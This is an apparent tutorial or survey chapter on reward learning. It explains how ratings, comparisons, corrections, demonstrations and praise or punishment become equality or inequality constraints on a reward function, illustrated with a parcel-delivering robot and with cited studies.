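# Encoding human feedback as constraints on a reward function

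## From human feedback to constraints on a reward

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers a goal from human feedback. The goal is expressed as a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour so that a planning or training algorithm can search for the behaviour with the highest score. Engineers can also write the rule by hand, but it then covers only the situations they had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target and keeping off the grass. She never thinks about lava, so her rule doesn't penalise it, and the robot drives straight through it.

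Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the term "inverse reward design" for the problem of inferring the reward a designer intended from the reward function she wrote (the proxy reward) and the environment she wrote it for. They treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants, and any other kind of feedback can be treated the same way. From here on, inverse reward design means inferring the intended reward from any kind of feedback. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this broader problem reward learning. Researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning when the data are demonstrations, and preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback when the data are comparisons.

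What people offer varies a lot. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, which presents an interface for collecting feedback, distinguish five types:

- evaluative feedback: a score for something the system did
- comparative feedback: this one is better than that one
- corrective feedback: an improved version of something the system did
- demonstrative feedback: the person performs the task
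- descriptive feedback: a judgment about a property of behaviour, such as contact with a carpet

They also separate absolute statements, which concern a single item, from relative ones, which compare items. A score for one item naturally becomes an equation, and a relative judgment becomes an inequality. Each piece of feedback is then a condition that a candidate reward function satisfies or fails, and together these conditions form a system of constraints to solve.

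All of this assumes that an intended reward function exists. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) concede in a footnote to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that it may not, especially where people judge the output by subjective and possibly inconsistent taste.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), an alternating sequence of states and actions. For example, a delivery robot's route through a room is a trajectory, and so is a language model's answer if the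 text so far counts as the state and the next word as the action.

A reward function r gives a number to each step. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of those numbers:

r(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a delivery bonus of 12 is worth about 8.7 if it arrives on the fourth move and about 5.7 if it arrives on the eighth. A discount below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. Tasks of limited length don't need discounting, and the robot example uses γ = 1. A policy's expected return is the average return of the trajectories it produces.

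Much of the mathematics also assumes that rewards are linear in features. A feature is a measured property of a step, and a weight sets how much that feature counts. Adding up the (discounted) features along a trajectory ξ gives a vector Φ(ξ), and the return is r(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ), where w is the vector of weights. The features are known in advance, and the weights are unknown. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses linear rewards throughout. This assumption is restrictive because if the person cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of weights can express it.

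For a concrete case, take a robot that delivers parcels across a carpeted room. Three features describe a route: whether the robot delivers the parcel, how many carpet cells it enters, and how many moves it makes. The return is

r(ξ) = d (if it delivers) − c·(carpet cells) − m·(moves).

The person's true weights are d = 12, c = 2 and m = 1, and the learning algorithm has no access to them. In room one, the robot has four options.

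| Route | Delivers | Carpet cells | Moves | Return as a formula | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | yes | 3 | 4 | d − 3c − 4m | 2 |
| edge | yes | 1 | 7 | d − c − 7m | 3 |
| detour | yes | 0 | 8 | d − 8m | 4 |
| stay | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour is best under the true weights. Inverse reward design aims to recover d, c and m from a person's reactions to these routes, or at least to estimate them closely enough that the robot also behaves well in other rooms.

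### The feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli count as feedback any statement f that the intended reward r\* lies in some set of reward functions R_f. The feasible set is the intersection of these sets, so it contains every reward function that satisfies all the constraints collected so far. A new item of feedback can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged. If more than one reward function remains, the intended reward is only partially identifiable.

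The definition allows constraints that an annotator would be unlikely to volunteer. One of Lazzati and Metelli's examples is that the reward of a certain step equals 80 percent of the return of a certain trajectory.

The idea appears earlier in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, where Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) used "feasible rewards set" for the reward functions that produce a desired trajectory in a given environment, within some tolerance. They found that people typically had an easier time designing rewards for environments where this set was large, which makes sense because many different rewards work there. But a large set also makes inference harder, because seeing the right behaviour reveals little about which of these rewards the person has in mind.

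With linear rewards the feasible set has a simple shape. Suppose the person prefers edge to across. The constraint is d − c − 7m ≥ d − 3c − 4m, which simplifies to 2c ≥ 3m. The delivery value d cancels because both routes deliver, so this preference carries no information about d at all. Written generally, a preference for ξ⁺ over ξ⁻ is the condition

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0,

and the weights that satisfy it fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane through the origin. The feasible set is the intersection of such half-spaces, a cone with its tip at the origin. Larian and colleagues cut the cone off at weight vectors of length 1 and use the remaining volume as a measure of how ambiguous the reward still is.

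### Treating feedback as a choice

A comparison directly gives an inequality between two rewards, but a shove, a sentence or a press of the off switch must first be translated into one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides a method for this. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice the person made, often without thinking of it as one, and translates it in three steps.

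1. **Name the choice set**, the options the person could have taken. For a comparison these are the two trajectories on display. For a demonstration they are all the trajectories the person could have performed. For the off switch there are two options, pressing it and leaving it alone.
2. **Name the grounding**, written ψ, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. A reward function scores trajectories, so it has no value for a button press until someone fixes what the press amounts to. Jeon and colleagues map "off" to the robot's route up to that moment followed by standing still, and "leave it alone" to the route the robot was going to take. An option can also stand for several trajectories at once. "Keep off the carpet" stands for every route that avoids the carpet, each with equal probability.
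3. **Assume that the person prefers higher reward.** The trajectory behind the option they took then scores at least as well as the trajectories behind the options they passed up.

An analyst can most easily go wrong at the first step. Jeon and colleagues describe implicit choice sets as a trade-off. Nobody could list every possible demonstration for a person to choose from, so letting the person search is very convenient. But nobody observes the set the person searches, and a wrong guess about it can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose a chair blocks the detour in room one, so the person walks the robot along the edge. If the analyst leaves the detour in the choice set, the constraint "edge is at least as good as detour" gives c ≤ m, which is false for the true weights. If the analyst takes the detour out, the same demonstration gives only the comparison with across, 2c ≥ 3m, which is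 true.

The recipe also applies to evidence that nobody meant as feedback. If a room has a worn path and a spotless carpet, the people who live there have presumably been walking around the carpet. Jeon and colleagues take the possible states of the room as the choice set and ground each state in the human histories that could have led to it. They also apply the recipe to a type of feedback they invented for the purpose, in which a person marks the best stretch of k steps in a longer trajectory. The choice set is all stretches of length k, each stretch stands for itself, and the constraint is that the marked stretch has at least as much reward as any other.

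### Why a reliable chooser yields an inequality

Nobody picks the best option every time. So Jeon and colleagues state the third step as a probability, and the hard constraint comes out as a limiting case. Write C for the choice set, o for an option in it, and o\* for the option the person took. The model is

P(o\* | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(o\*))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(o))), with the sum over all o in C.

Economists and psychologists know this as the Boltzmann or Boltzmann-rational choice model. When an option stands for a distribution over trajectories, its expected return takes the place of r(ψ(o)). The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. Take a person choosing among the four routes of room one, with returns 2, 3, 4 and 0:

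- At β = 0 the person picks at random, 25 percent for each route.
- At β = 1 the probabilities are about 66 percent for detour, 24 for edge, 9 for across and 1 for stay.
- At β = 5 detour has more than 99 percent.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by supposing we know only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available return. Many probability distributions fit that description. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it builds in no further information, and each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. In room one, the shortfall is 1.75 at β = 0, about 0.47 at β = 1 and about 0.007 at β = 5. I think this derivation makes the exponential a sensible default when we know nothing else about the person, but it leaves open whether real people choose that way.

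To see what happens as β grows, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator:

P(o\* | r) = 1 / Σ exp(−β·[r(ψ(o\*)) − r(ψ(o))]).

The term for the chosen option itself is always 1. The other terms depend on the sign of the bracket:

- If an alternative has a lower return than the chosen option, the bracket is positive and the term shrinks to 0.
- If an alternative has the same return, the term stays at 1.
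- If an alternative has a higher return, the bracket is negative, the term grows without bound, and the whole probability goes to 0.

So in the limit a reward function can account for the observed choice only if no alternative beats it:

r(ψ(o\*)) ≥ r(ψ(o)) for every o in C.

This is the constraint form of the recipe, and Jeon and colleagues point out that early work on learning from demonstrations already used it. Larian and colleagues take the same limit for demonstrations, comparisons, stops and corrections, and obtain the linear half-space condition each time. The sign is ≥ rather than > because k options tied for best each keep probability 1/k in the limit. A slightly awkward consequence is that a reward function that gives all behaviour the same score satisfies every inequality that feedback could produce.

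Taking β to infinity also changes how an algorithm learns from a choice. With a finite β, the algorithm multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the probability of the observed choice under that function. A reward function that fits the choice badly becomes less likely, but later choices can make it more likely again. With an infinite β, the algorithm eliminates every reward function that violates the inequality, so one mistake by the person is enough to eliminate the true one.

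### The basic constraint for each type

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) applies the recipe to six types of feedback. In the table below, which follows the paper's appendix, v is a number that the person states and f is a set of feature values, such as "on carpet".

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: v for ξ | every score on the scale, paired with ξ | ξ, whatever the score | r(ξ) = v |
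| Comparison: ξ₁ over ξ₂ | the two trajectories | each stands for itself | r(ξ₁) ≥ r(ξ₂) |
| Correction: ξ changed to ξ′ | every possible change to ξ | the changed trajectory | r(ξ′) ≥ r(ξ) |
| Demonstration: ξ_D | all trajectories | each stands for itself | r(ξ_D) ≥ r(ξ) for every ξ |
| Description: v for f | every combination of feature values and a number | the state-action pairs with features f | r(pairs with f) = v |
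| Feature preference: f₁ over f₂ | the two sets of feature values | the state-action pairs with those features | r(pairs with f₁) ≥ r(pairs with f₂) |

Some rows constrain the reward much more than others. A comparison gives one inequality, while a demonstration gives one for every other trajectory the person could have performed. In room one, a single demonstration gives three.

The table's constraint for corrections only requires that the corrected trajectory beat the original. If the person could have changed the trajectory in any way, the recipe gives a stronger constraint, which requires the change they picked to beat every other change. Jeon and colleagues write the constraint for physical corrections in this form. The recipe gives the weaker constraint when the choice set contains only the original and corrected trajectories, a case Jeon and colleagues list separately as "improvement".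 The weaker constraint is safer, since a person who nudges a robot has seldom considered every possible nudge.

The description row is a little vague about what it means for a group of state-action pairs to have the value v. In their experiments, Metz and colleagues cluster similar pairs and use each cluster's average reward, which is one reasonable definition.

Jeon and colleagues also cover types of feedback that the table omits, including stops, instructions and hand-written proxy rewards. These all become inequalities, some between expected returns.

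Every row restricts the same unknown r, so constraints of different types can go into one system. Jeon and colleagues give an example of a robot arm that trades off efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table, starting with 1,371 candidate weight vectors. A hand-written reward that produces good motion in two training environments rules out many candidates, but the rest still produce different motions in two test environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison leaves only candidates that produce the right motion in all four. They constructed the example to show the mechanism, using known true weights and no live users. It shows that the translation works when the feedback is correct, but doesn't show how often real feedback is correct.

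### The equalities need a further assumption

The two equalities in the table do not follow from the choice recipe. For a rating, the choice set holds every score on the scale, each paired with the same trajectory ξ. The grounding maps every pair to ξ, because giving a route a 7 instead of a 3 does not change the route. The third step therefore produces r(ξ) ≥ r(ξ), which holds for any reward function. The probabilistic version is equally uninformative, because ten scores that all map to the same trajectory each have probability 10 percent, regardless of the weights. The same happens with descriptions, where the grounding ignores the stated number.

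So the equation r(ξ) = v must come from a different assumption, that the person works out the trajectory's return and states it in the units of the reward function. This is legitimate feedback under Lazzati and Metelli's definition, since it confines r\* to a set. But the person must do far more than prefer higher reward. Suppose someone thinks well of the detour and gives it 8 out of 10. The equality becomes d − 8m = 8. Under the true weights the left side is 4, so the constraint excludes those weights, even though the person used the ten-point scale in the ordinary way.

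This problem could hardly arise in the experiments of Metz and colleagues, because software produced the ratings. It divided the range of returns into ten numbered bins of equal width, so each step up in score matched an equal step up in return. Human ratings may not track returns this evenly. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning from several feedback types at once, treats ratings as ordinal information only and allows the boundaries between neighbouring scores to be unevenly spaced.

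Other readings avoid the equality. Jeon and colleagues interpret a reward or punishment from a human trainer as a choice between what the robot did and what the trainer expected it to do, which again gives an inequality. For descriptions, Metz and colleagues suggest in *RLHF-Blender* that the presence of a desirable feature should raise the predicted reward. These constraints are weaker than an equality but much more plausible.

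In general, more choice data would not supply the missing equation. Adding the same constant to the return of every trajectory changes no choice probability, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula. We can therefore learn only the differences between returns from choices. The robot example avoids this problem only because its formula sets the return of stay to 0, so the difference between another trajectory's return and that of stay is simply the other trajectory's return.

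### Scale, and how to draw the feasible set

The inequalities also cannot determine the overall scale of the weights. Each one compares two weighted sums, so it still holds when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. If (d, c, m) = (12, 2, 1) satisfies 2c ≥ 3m, then so do (24, 4, 2) and (1.2, 0.2, 0.1). All three rank the routes in the same order and lead to the same behaviour. The boundary of every half-space passes through the origin, so the feasible set consists of whole rays from the origin, and feedback of this kind can at best single out one ray.

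In practice, we can pick one weight vector to represent each ray. In their experiments, Jeon and colleagues keep only weight vectors of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. For the delivery robot, setting m = 1 is simpler and measures everything in moves. Then c = 2 means that entering a carpet cell is as bad as two extra moves, and d = 12 means that a delivery is worth twelve moves. Only c and d remain unknown, so we can draw the feasible set as a region in the plane, with c from 0 to 5 on one axis and d from 0 to 20 on the other.

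Setting m = 1 assumes that the person wants the robot to make fewer moves. This excludes people who don't mind how long the robot takes (m = 0) and people who enjoy watching it drive around (m below 0). The ranges for c and d are also assumptions. They exclude anyone who wants the robot on the carpet and limit how much a delivery can matter.

An equality such as d − 8m = 8 sets its own scale, because the 8 on the right-hand side does not scale with the weights. Drawing it in the m = 1 plane adds the assumption that one point on the person's rating scale is worth exactly one move.

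In this plane each inequality is a straight cut. The preference for edge over across, 2c ≥ 3m, becomes c ≥ 1.5 and removes the left-hand 30 percent of the rectangle. The plane also shows which route is best under each candidate reward:

- detour, where c is at least 4/3 and d is at least 8
- across, where c is at most 4/3 and d is at least 3c + 4
- stay, in the rest of the rectangle, where the parcel is not worth the trip

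Edge is not on the list because no point in the plane makes it the best route. It does at least as well as across only when c ≥ 1.5, and at least as well as detour only when c ≤ 1. The true reward, at c = 2 and d = 12, lies well inside the detour region. So does c = 5 and d = 9, which describes a person who cares far more about the carpet and somewhat less about the parcel. In room one, the robot would take the same route for both people.

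## Ratings, rewards and punishments

A rating comes with a number attached, and the equality r(ξ) = v takes that number to be the return. When it really is the return, a few ratings settle everything. Suppose the person gives detour, edge and across the marks 4, 3 and 2:

- d − 8m = 4
- d − c − 7m = 3
- d − 3c − 4m = 2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c − m = 1, and subtracting the third from the second gives 2c − 3m = 1. The only solution is d = 12, c = 2 and m = 1. Three ratings recover the true weights, including their scale, which comparisons cannot determine however many there are.

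If the same person instead marks the same routes out of ten and gives 10, 9 and 6, the order stays the same, but the equations give d = 2, c = 0 and m = −1. The carpet no longer affects the reward, and the robot earns a point for every move. The mistake doesn't show in room one, because the longest route there is also the best. In a room with space to wander, the robot would delay the delivery for as long as it could.

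### What the equality assumes

The person's ratings and the robot's returns must have the same zero. In the robot's formula, stay has a return of 0. A scale from 1 to 10 has no 0, so giving stay the lowest mark produces the constraint 0 = 1, which no weights can satisfy. Generous marking causes a less obvious error. If the person adds six points to every true return and gives 10, 9 and 8, the solution has the right c and m but d = 18. The robot then makes deliveries that take 15 moves, which this person would rather it skipped.

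Ratings also need a common unit, though this often matters less. Doubling the marks to 8, 6 and 4 gives weights of (24, 4, 2), which lie on the same ray as the true weights and lead to the same behaviour. The unit does matter when the ratings are combined with other equations in one system. If one person gives the detour 4 and another gives it 8, no reward function satisfies both ratings, even if the two people want the same thing.

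Unequal steps on the scale cause the worst errors. If p is the gap between the marks for detour and edge, and q is the gap between edge and across, the equations give m = 2p − q and c = 3p − q, so moves earn a reward once q is more than twice p. We'd expect marks like 10, 9 and 6, where q = 3p, from someone who bunches good routes near the top of the scale.

The solution is sensitive to small rating errors. If the accurate marks 4, 3 and 2 are kept except for edge, which rises from 3 to 4, the same formulas give d = −12, c = −2 and m = −2, so the reward for a delivery changes from 12 to −12. Extra ratings would reduce the effect of a random error like this one, but not of a habit such as bunching, which would distort every new rating in the same way.

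Finally, the rating must cover the whole trajectory. A person who rates how well the robot did per move would give detour and across the same rating, since a return of 4 over eight moves and a return of 2 over four moves both average 0.5 per move. People also rate fragments of trajectories. The first two moves of the detour have a return of −2 because the delivery is still to come, but someone who sees where the robot is heading may well rate them highly.

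### A scale made by software

The simulated ratings in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* satisfy the equal-steps assumption by construction, because they come from ten equal bins, numbered 1 to 10. Metz and colleagues set the bins using the discounted returns of a calibration set of trajectory segments, up to 50 steps long. If L is the lowest return in the set and h is the width of a bin, a segment with return R gets a rating of about

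v ≈ (R − L)/h + ½.

They then trained a neural network to predict rewards whose sum over a segment was as close as possible to the segment's rating. A network that does this perfectly has learned the right-hand side of the formula, which is the return shifted by one constant and divided by another. Both constants depend on which segments were in the calibration set.

In room one the returns run from 0 to 4, so each bin is 0.4 wide. Detour, edge and across get 10, 8 and 6, and stay gets 1. The first three ratings give (26, 4, 2), or (13, 2, 1) measured in moves, which is nearly right. If the calibration set also includes a trajectory in which the robot wanders for six moves and delivers nothing, the lowest return becomes −6 and each bin becomes 1 wide. Detour and edge then both land in the top bin and across gets 9, although nobody has changed their mind about the three routes. The solution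 becomes d = 2, c = −1 and m = −1, so the robot earns points for walking, and more for walking on the carpet.

This example exaggerates the rounding problem because it fits three weights to three ratings. Metz and colleagues used datasets of 10,000 segments, and rounding errors mostly average out over that many, but the shift does not. Even the worst segment gets a 1, so the network has to predict an average reward of about +0.02 per step over 50 steps, whatever the true return was. Where an episode can end early, this rewards the agent for prolonging it.

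Metz and colleagues standardised the predicted rewards for agents trained with the PPO algorithm by subtracting a running mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes a constant bonus per step and puts the rewards on a fixed scale. Agents trained with SAC received the unmodified predictions.

### Weaker constraints for the same rating

An analyst who doubts some of these assumptions can drop them and keep the rest. The table shows how to interpret the marks 10, 9 and 6 under each choice of assumptions. The person who gave the marks still has true weights of (12, 2, 1).

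| Encoding | Constraint for a mark of v | What 10, 9, 6 implies | True weights allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | r(ξ) = v | d = 2, c = 0, m = −1 | no |
| Interval | v − ½ ≤ r(ξ) ≤ v + ½ | m between −4 and 2 | no |
| Unknown thresholds | ηᵥ₋₁ ≤ r(ξ) ≤ ηᵥ, with every η unknown | c ≥ m and 2c ≥ 3m | yes |
| Offset and scale | v = a + b·r(ξ), with a and b > 0 unknown for each rater | c = 0 and m < 0 | no |
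| Order only | r(ξ) ≥ r(ξ′) if the same rater gave ξ the higher mark on the same occasion | c ≥ m and 2c ≥ 3m | yes |

An interval allows for rounding. Its bounds don't have to be half a point either side, but the analyst has to know them. They are known exactly for the software ratings, so a 10 in room one correctly implies a return between 3.6 and 4. Intervals also show how much of the equality's precision was false. If the accurate marks 4, 3 and 2 could each be off by half a point, m could be anything from −2 to 4 and c anything from −2 to 6.

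When the bounds are unknown, the algorithm can solve for them together with the weights. In *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, Arenz and Neumann place an unknown reward threshold η between each pair of neighbouring star ratings. Every trajectory with the lower rating must have a reward of at most η, and every trajectory with the higher rating a reward of at least η. The constraints stay linear, and there are far fewer than direct comparisons between trajectories would require. With 1,000 trajectories at each of ten ratings, even comparing only neighbouring ratings takes 9 million inequalities, while the thresholds need 18,000.

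Arenz and Neumann tested this on an 8-by-8 grid with simulated raters. They assigned stars so that each rating was about equally common, which generally leaves the thresholds unevenly spaced in reward. The method still came close to the true reward, though it needed many ratings. They seem right to keep the equality constraint for cases where someone knows a trajectory's actual reward, for example when a physical measurement of grip quality defines it.

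Giving each rater an offset and a scale removes the assumption that raters share a zero and a unit, but still assumes that each rater's steps are equal. This suits a rater who is merely generous. Marks of 9, 8 and 7 correctly give c = 2m, but they don't determine d because all three routes deliver. If the rater also gives doing nothing (stay) a 5, the offset is known and d = 12m follows, so it's well worth asking for that rating. The encoding doesn't help with marks of 10, 9 and 6, where the steps are uneven.

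If a single rater never errs, constraints with unknown thresholds allow exactly the same reward functions as constraints that use only the order of the marks. The two allow different reward functions when marks come from different people or different rooms. Thresholds place every route marked 9 above every route marked 6, even if the routes are in different rooms. This is wrong for a rater who gives a 10 to the best available route in each room, since the best route in a bad room may be worse than a mediocre one elsewhere. Comparing marks only within a room avoids the problem, but it gives no information about how routes in different rooms compare.

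### Ratings of language model answers

The same choice comes up in training reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. Under the equality, two answers with the same rating must have the same reward. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, checked this by having annotators rate two answers on a five-point scale and then say which was better. In 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer.

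That figure probably overstates the case. Annotators could not call two valid answers equally good, and the researchers kept only the three most similar of the three to five judgments on each pair. If annotators chose at random between the two "slightly better" options, three annotators would all agree a quarter of the time, and at least three out of five would always agree. Still, annotators can surely distinguish more than five levels of quality, and any encoding that gives each level a range of values allows for this.

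Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same answers. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The model trained on ordinary comparisons scored 91.5, and the one trained on comparisons weighted by the strength of the preference scored 92.7. RewardBench only tests order, so we can't infer from these scores whether the distances between ratings mean anything.

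More recent work often treats the levels as ordered categories. *WildReward* (2026) trains on four-level labels drawn from users' conversations, with a method that doesn't assume equal gaps between the levels. But it scores an answer by the expected value of the predicted label, and averaging the numbers 1 to 4 assumes equal gaps again. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns the thresholds between levels together with the reward, using seven-level judgments of how much better one answer is than another.

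*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues against reducing feedback to rankings alone. Suppose two people agree on which answer is better for each of two prompts, but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical. If one model gives the better answer only on the first prompt and another only on the second, the two people will want different models, so no algorithm that uses only the comparisons can always choose correctly for both.

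Whitfill and Slocum don't think ordinary rating scales solve this, because a 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully a fifth as good as a 5 out of 5. They asked five annotators how much money they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. If an annotator would pay w to replace ξ with ξ′, the constraint is r(ξ′) − r(ξ) = w, which doesn't require a common zero. In room one, if a person would pay 1 to replace edge with detour and 1 to replace across with edge, then c = 2 and m = 1, but d is not constrained.

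Dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation gives a common unit, but it treats someone who cares a great deal and someone who barely cares as if they had the same stakes. Also, no money changed hands. Still, the amounts carry some information. In a small test where annotators also chose between two whole models, training on the amounts picked the model they preferred 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for training on order.

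### Reward and punishment

The simplest rating has two levels, approval and disapproval. Encoding approval as r(ξ) ≥ 0 and disapproval as r(ξ) ≤ 0 can exclude the true weights. Suppose the robot takes across and the person punishes it. The encoding then requires d − 3c − 4m ≤ 0, but the left side is 2 under the true weights. The person would rather have the parcel delivered over the carpet than not at all, and punished the robot because it could have gone along the edge.

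Jeon and colleagues propose comparing the robot's route with the one the person expected, which avoids this error. If the person expected edge, which the robot doesn't need to have ever taken, the punishment means r(edge) ≥ r(across), or 2c ≥ 3m, which is true. If they expected detour, it means 3c ≥ 4m, which is also true. The literal reading is the special case in which the person expected the robot to stay put, because stay has a return of 0.

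Reading feedback literally causes a second problem when an algorithm treats each button press as reward to collect. If people praise the robot for stepping off the carpet, it can step back on and off again for more praise. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provides the best direct evidence that people judge against a baseline. In its experiment, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Participants saw examples of bad, alright and good behaviour, and were told that earlier training had left their dog at one of these levels. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

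The dog behaved at its stated level for two runs. In the third run every dog did the same thing, the alright behaviour. Participants responded to each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). These are the responses to the first step of the third run:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | +9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
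| good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The same step earned praise after bad behaviour and punishment otherwise, a change of sign that a fixed reward for the step cannot explain. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. This result covers one step in one simple task, and the instructions drew attention to the dog's history.

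### Which baseline?

MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the advantage of an action over the learner's current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, and V^π(s) is the expected return if it follows π from s. Praise then means Q^π(s, a) ≥ V^π(s). With linear rewards, both sides are weighted sums of expected features, so this constraint is another half-space.

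Suppose the robot takes edge with probability x and across otherwise. Its expected return is 2 + x, and the advantage of edge is 1 − x. Praise for edge should therefore fade as the robot learns to take it. Trainers do taper off their feedback, as MacGlashan and colleagues note, although fatigue could also explain that. An algorithm that treats feedback as independent of the policy may rate edge lower as the praise fades, and unlearn it.

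Once the robot usually takes the detour, the advantage of edge is negative and the person starts to punish the robot for taking it. The earlier praise meant 2c ≥ 3m and the later punishment means c ≥ m, and both are true. But if the praise and punishment are read literally, together they require edge to have a return of exactly 0, when its true return is 3. So anyone who stores rewards and punishments for later use should also store what the robot was doing at the time.

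COACH, the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues built on this model, uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly, without inferring a reward. They show that it converges to a local optimum if people report the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the robot in the COACH experiments made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a button press arrived roughly 6 to 24 decisions after the one it was about.

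The dog experiment does not fit the advantage model perfectly. The alright dog repeated what it had done in the two earlier runs, so its advantage over its own policy should have been about zero, but participants gave it −18.3 on average. They had seen what a good dog does, and perhaps they compared the alright dog with that.

Metz and colleagues explored a baseline of this kind for simulated ratings. They score a segment by how far it falls short of an expert:

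shortfall = V_e(start) − (discounted reward earned + γ^H·V_e(end)),

where V_e is the expected return of an expert policy from a given state and H is the length of the segment. This also deals with fragments. Two moves into the detour, the robot has earned −2 and an expert could still earn 6, so the shortfall is 4 − (−2 + 6) = 0 and the fragment deserves full marks. In the simulated walking tasks the shortfall was almost the same as the negative return, and Metz and colleagues used plain returns for their main experiments. They expected the shortfall to be more useful in tasks where rewards are rare, since a short segment there may contain no reward at all.

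Often nobody knows which baseline the person had in mind. A cautious analyst can then take the punishment of across to mean only that some other available route is at least as good. In the plane with m = 1, this removes the region where across is strictly the best route, about 19 percent of the rectangle, and keeps the true weights. The constraint requires at least one of several inequalities to hold, so the remaining region is no longer convex and a linear solver can't handle it in a single run. Praise constrains the reward much less under this reading, because it rules out only the rewards that make the praised route strictly the worst one available.

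## Comparisons and rankings

A person who says that the detour is better than across doesn't have to put a number on either route. Generous marking, uneven steps and a missing zero can therefore do no harm. In exchange, each answer carries little information, because it gives a single inequality. With linear rewards, r(ξ₁) ≥ r(ξ₂) becomes

w·(Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)) ≥ 0.

For the robot, w = (d, c, m), and carpet cells and moves count as negative features. Detour has Φ = (1, 0, −8) and across has Φ = (1, −3, −4), so the difference is (0, 3, −4). A preference for detour over across means 3c ≥ 4m. With m = 1, this becomes c ≥ 4/3, which leaves 73 percent of the rectangle.

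The feature difference between the two routes is perpendicular to the half-space's boundary, so the choice of pair sets the boundary's orientation, and the person's answer determines only which side is kept. Detour and across both deliver, so learning about d requires comparing one of them with a route that doesn't. A preference for detour over stay gives d ≥ 8m. Together, the two answers leave 44 percent of the space, the region where detour is the best of the four routes.

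### Ties, rankings and strength

Suppose the person calls detour and edge about equally good. The literal encoding is the equality c = m, which shrinks the region to a line. The true returns are 4 and 3, so the line misses the true weights. A band of indifference is more plausible:

−δ ≤ r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂) ≤ δ.

With δ = 1 and m = 1 this puts c between 0 and 2, which keeps the true weights, though only just.

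*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses a probabilistic version in which δ is the smallest difference the person can perceive. The person picks ξ₁ with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ + r(ξ₂) − r(ξ₁))), picks ξ₂ by the same formula with the two swapped, and says "about equal" the rest of the time. With δ = 1, someone comparing detour with edge picks detour 50 percent of the time, edge 12 percent, and "about equal" 38 percent. When "about equal" is offered, a reliable chooser's picking ξ₁ implies that its reward is higher by at least δ, so the analyst needs to know which options the person had.

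A ranking of k items contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, but the k − 1 neighbouring pairs imply all the others. If the person ranks detour, edge, across, stay, the constraints are:

- detour over edge: c ≥ m
- edge over across: 2c ≥ 3m
- across over stay: d ≥ 3c + 4m

Adding the first two constraints gives 3c ≥ 4m, the constraint for ranking detour over across. In general, none of the k − 1 constraints follows from the rest, but the features can make one redundant. Here 2c ≥ 3m already implies c ≥ m, because m is positive. The full ranking leaves 22 percent of the rectangle, half of what remains if the person names only the best route. Further ranking rules out less and less, and even a complete ranking of every possible route can be consistent with several reward functions.

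The usual probabilistic model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best item, then the best of the remainder, and so on. At β = 1, the true ranking of the four routes has probability 0.66 × 0.71 × 0.88, or about 41 percent. As β grows, each choice becomes a constraint that the chosen item is at least as good as everything left, which gives the inequalities above.

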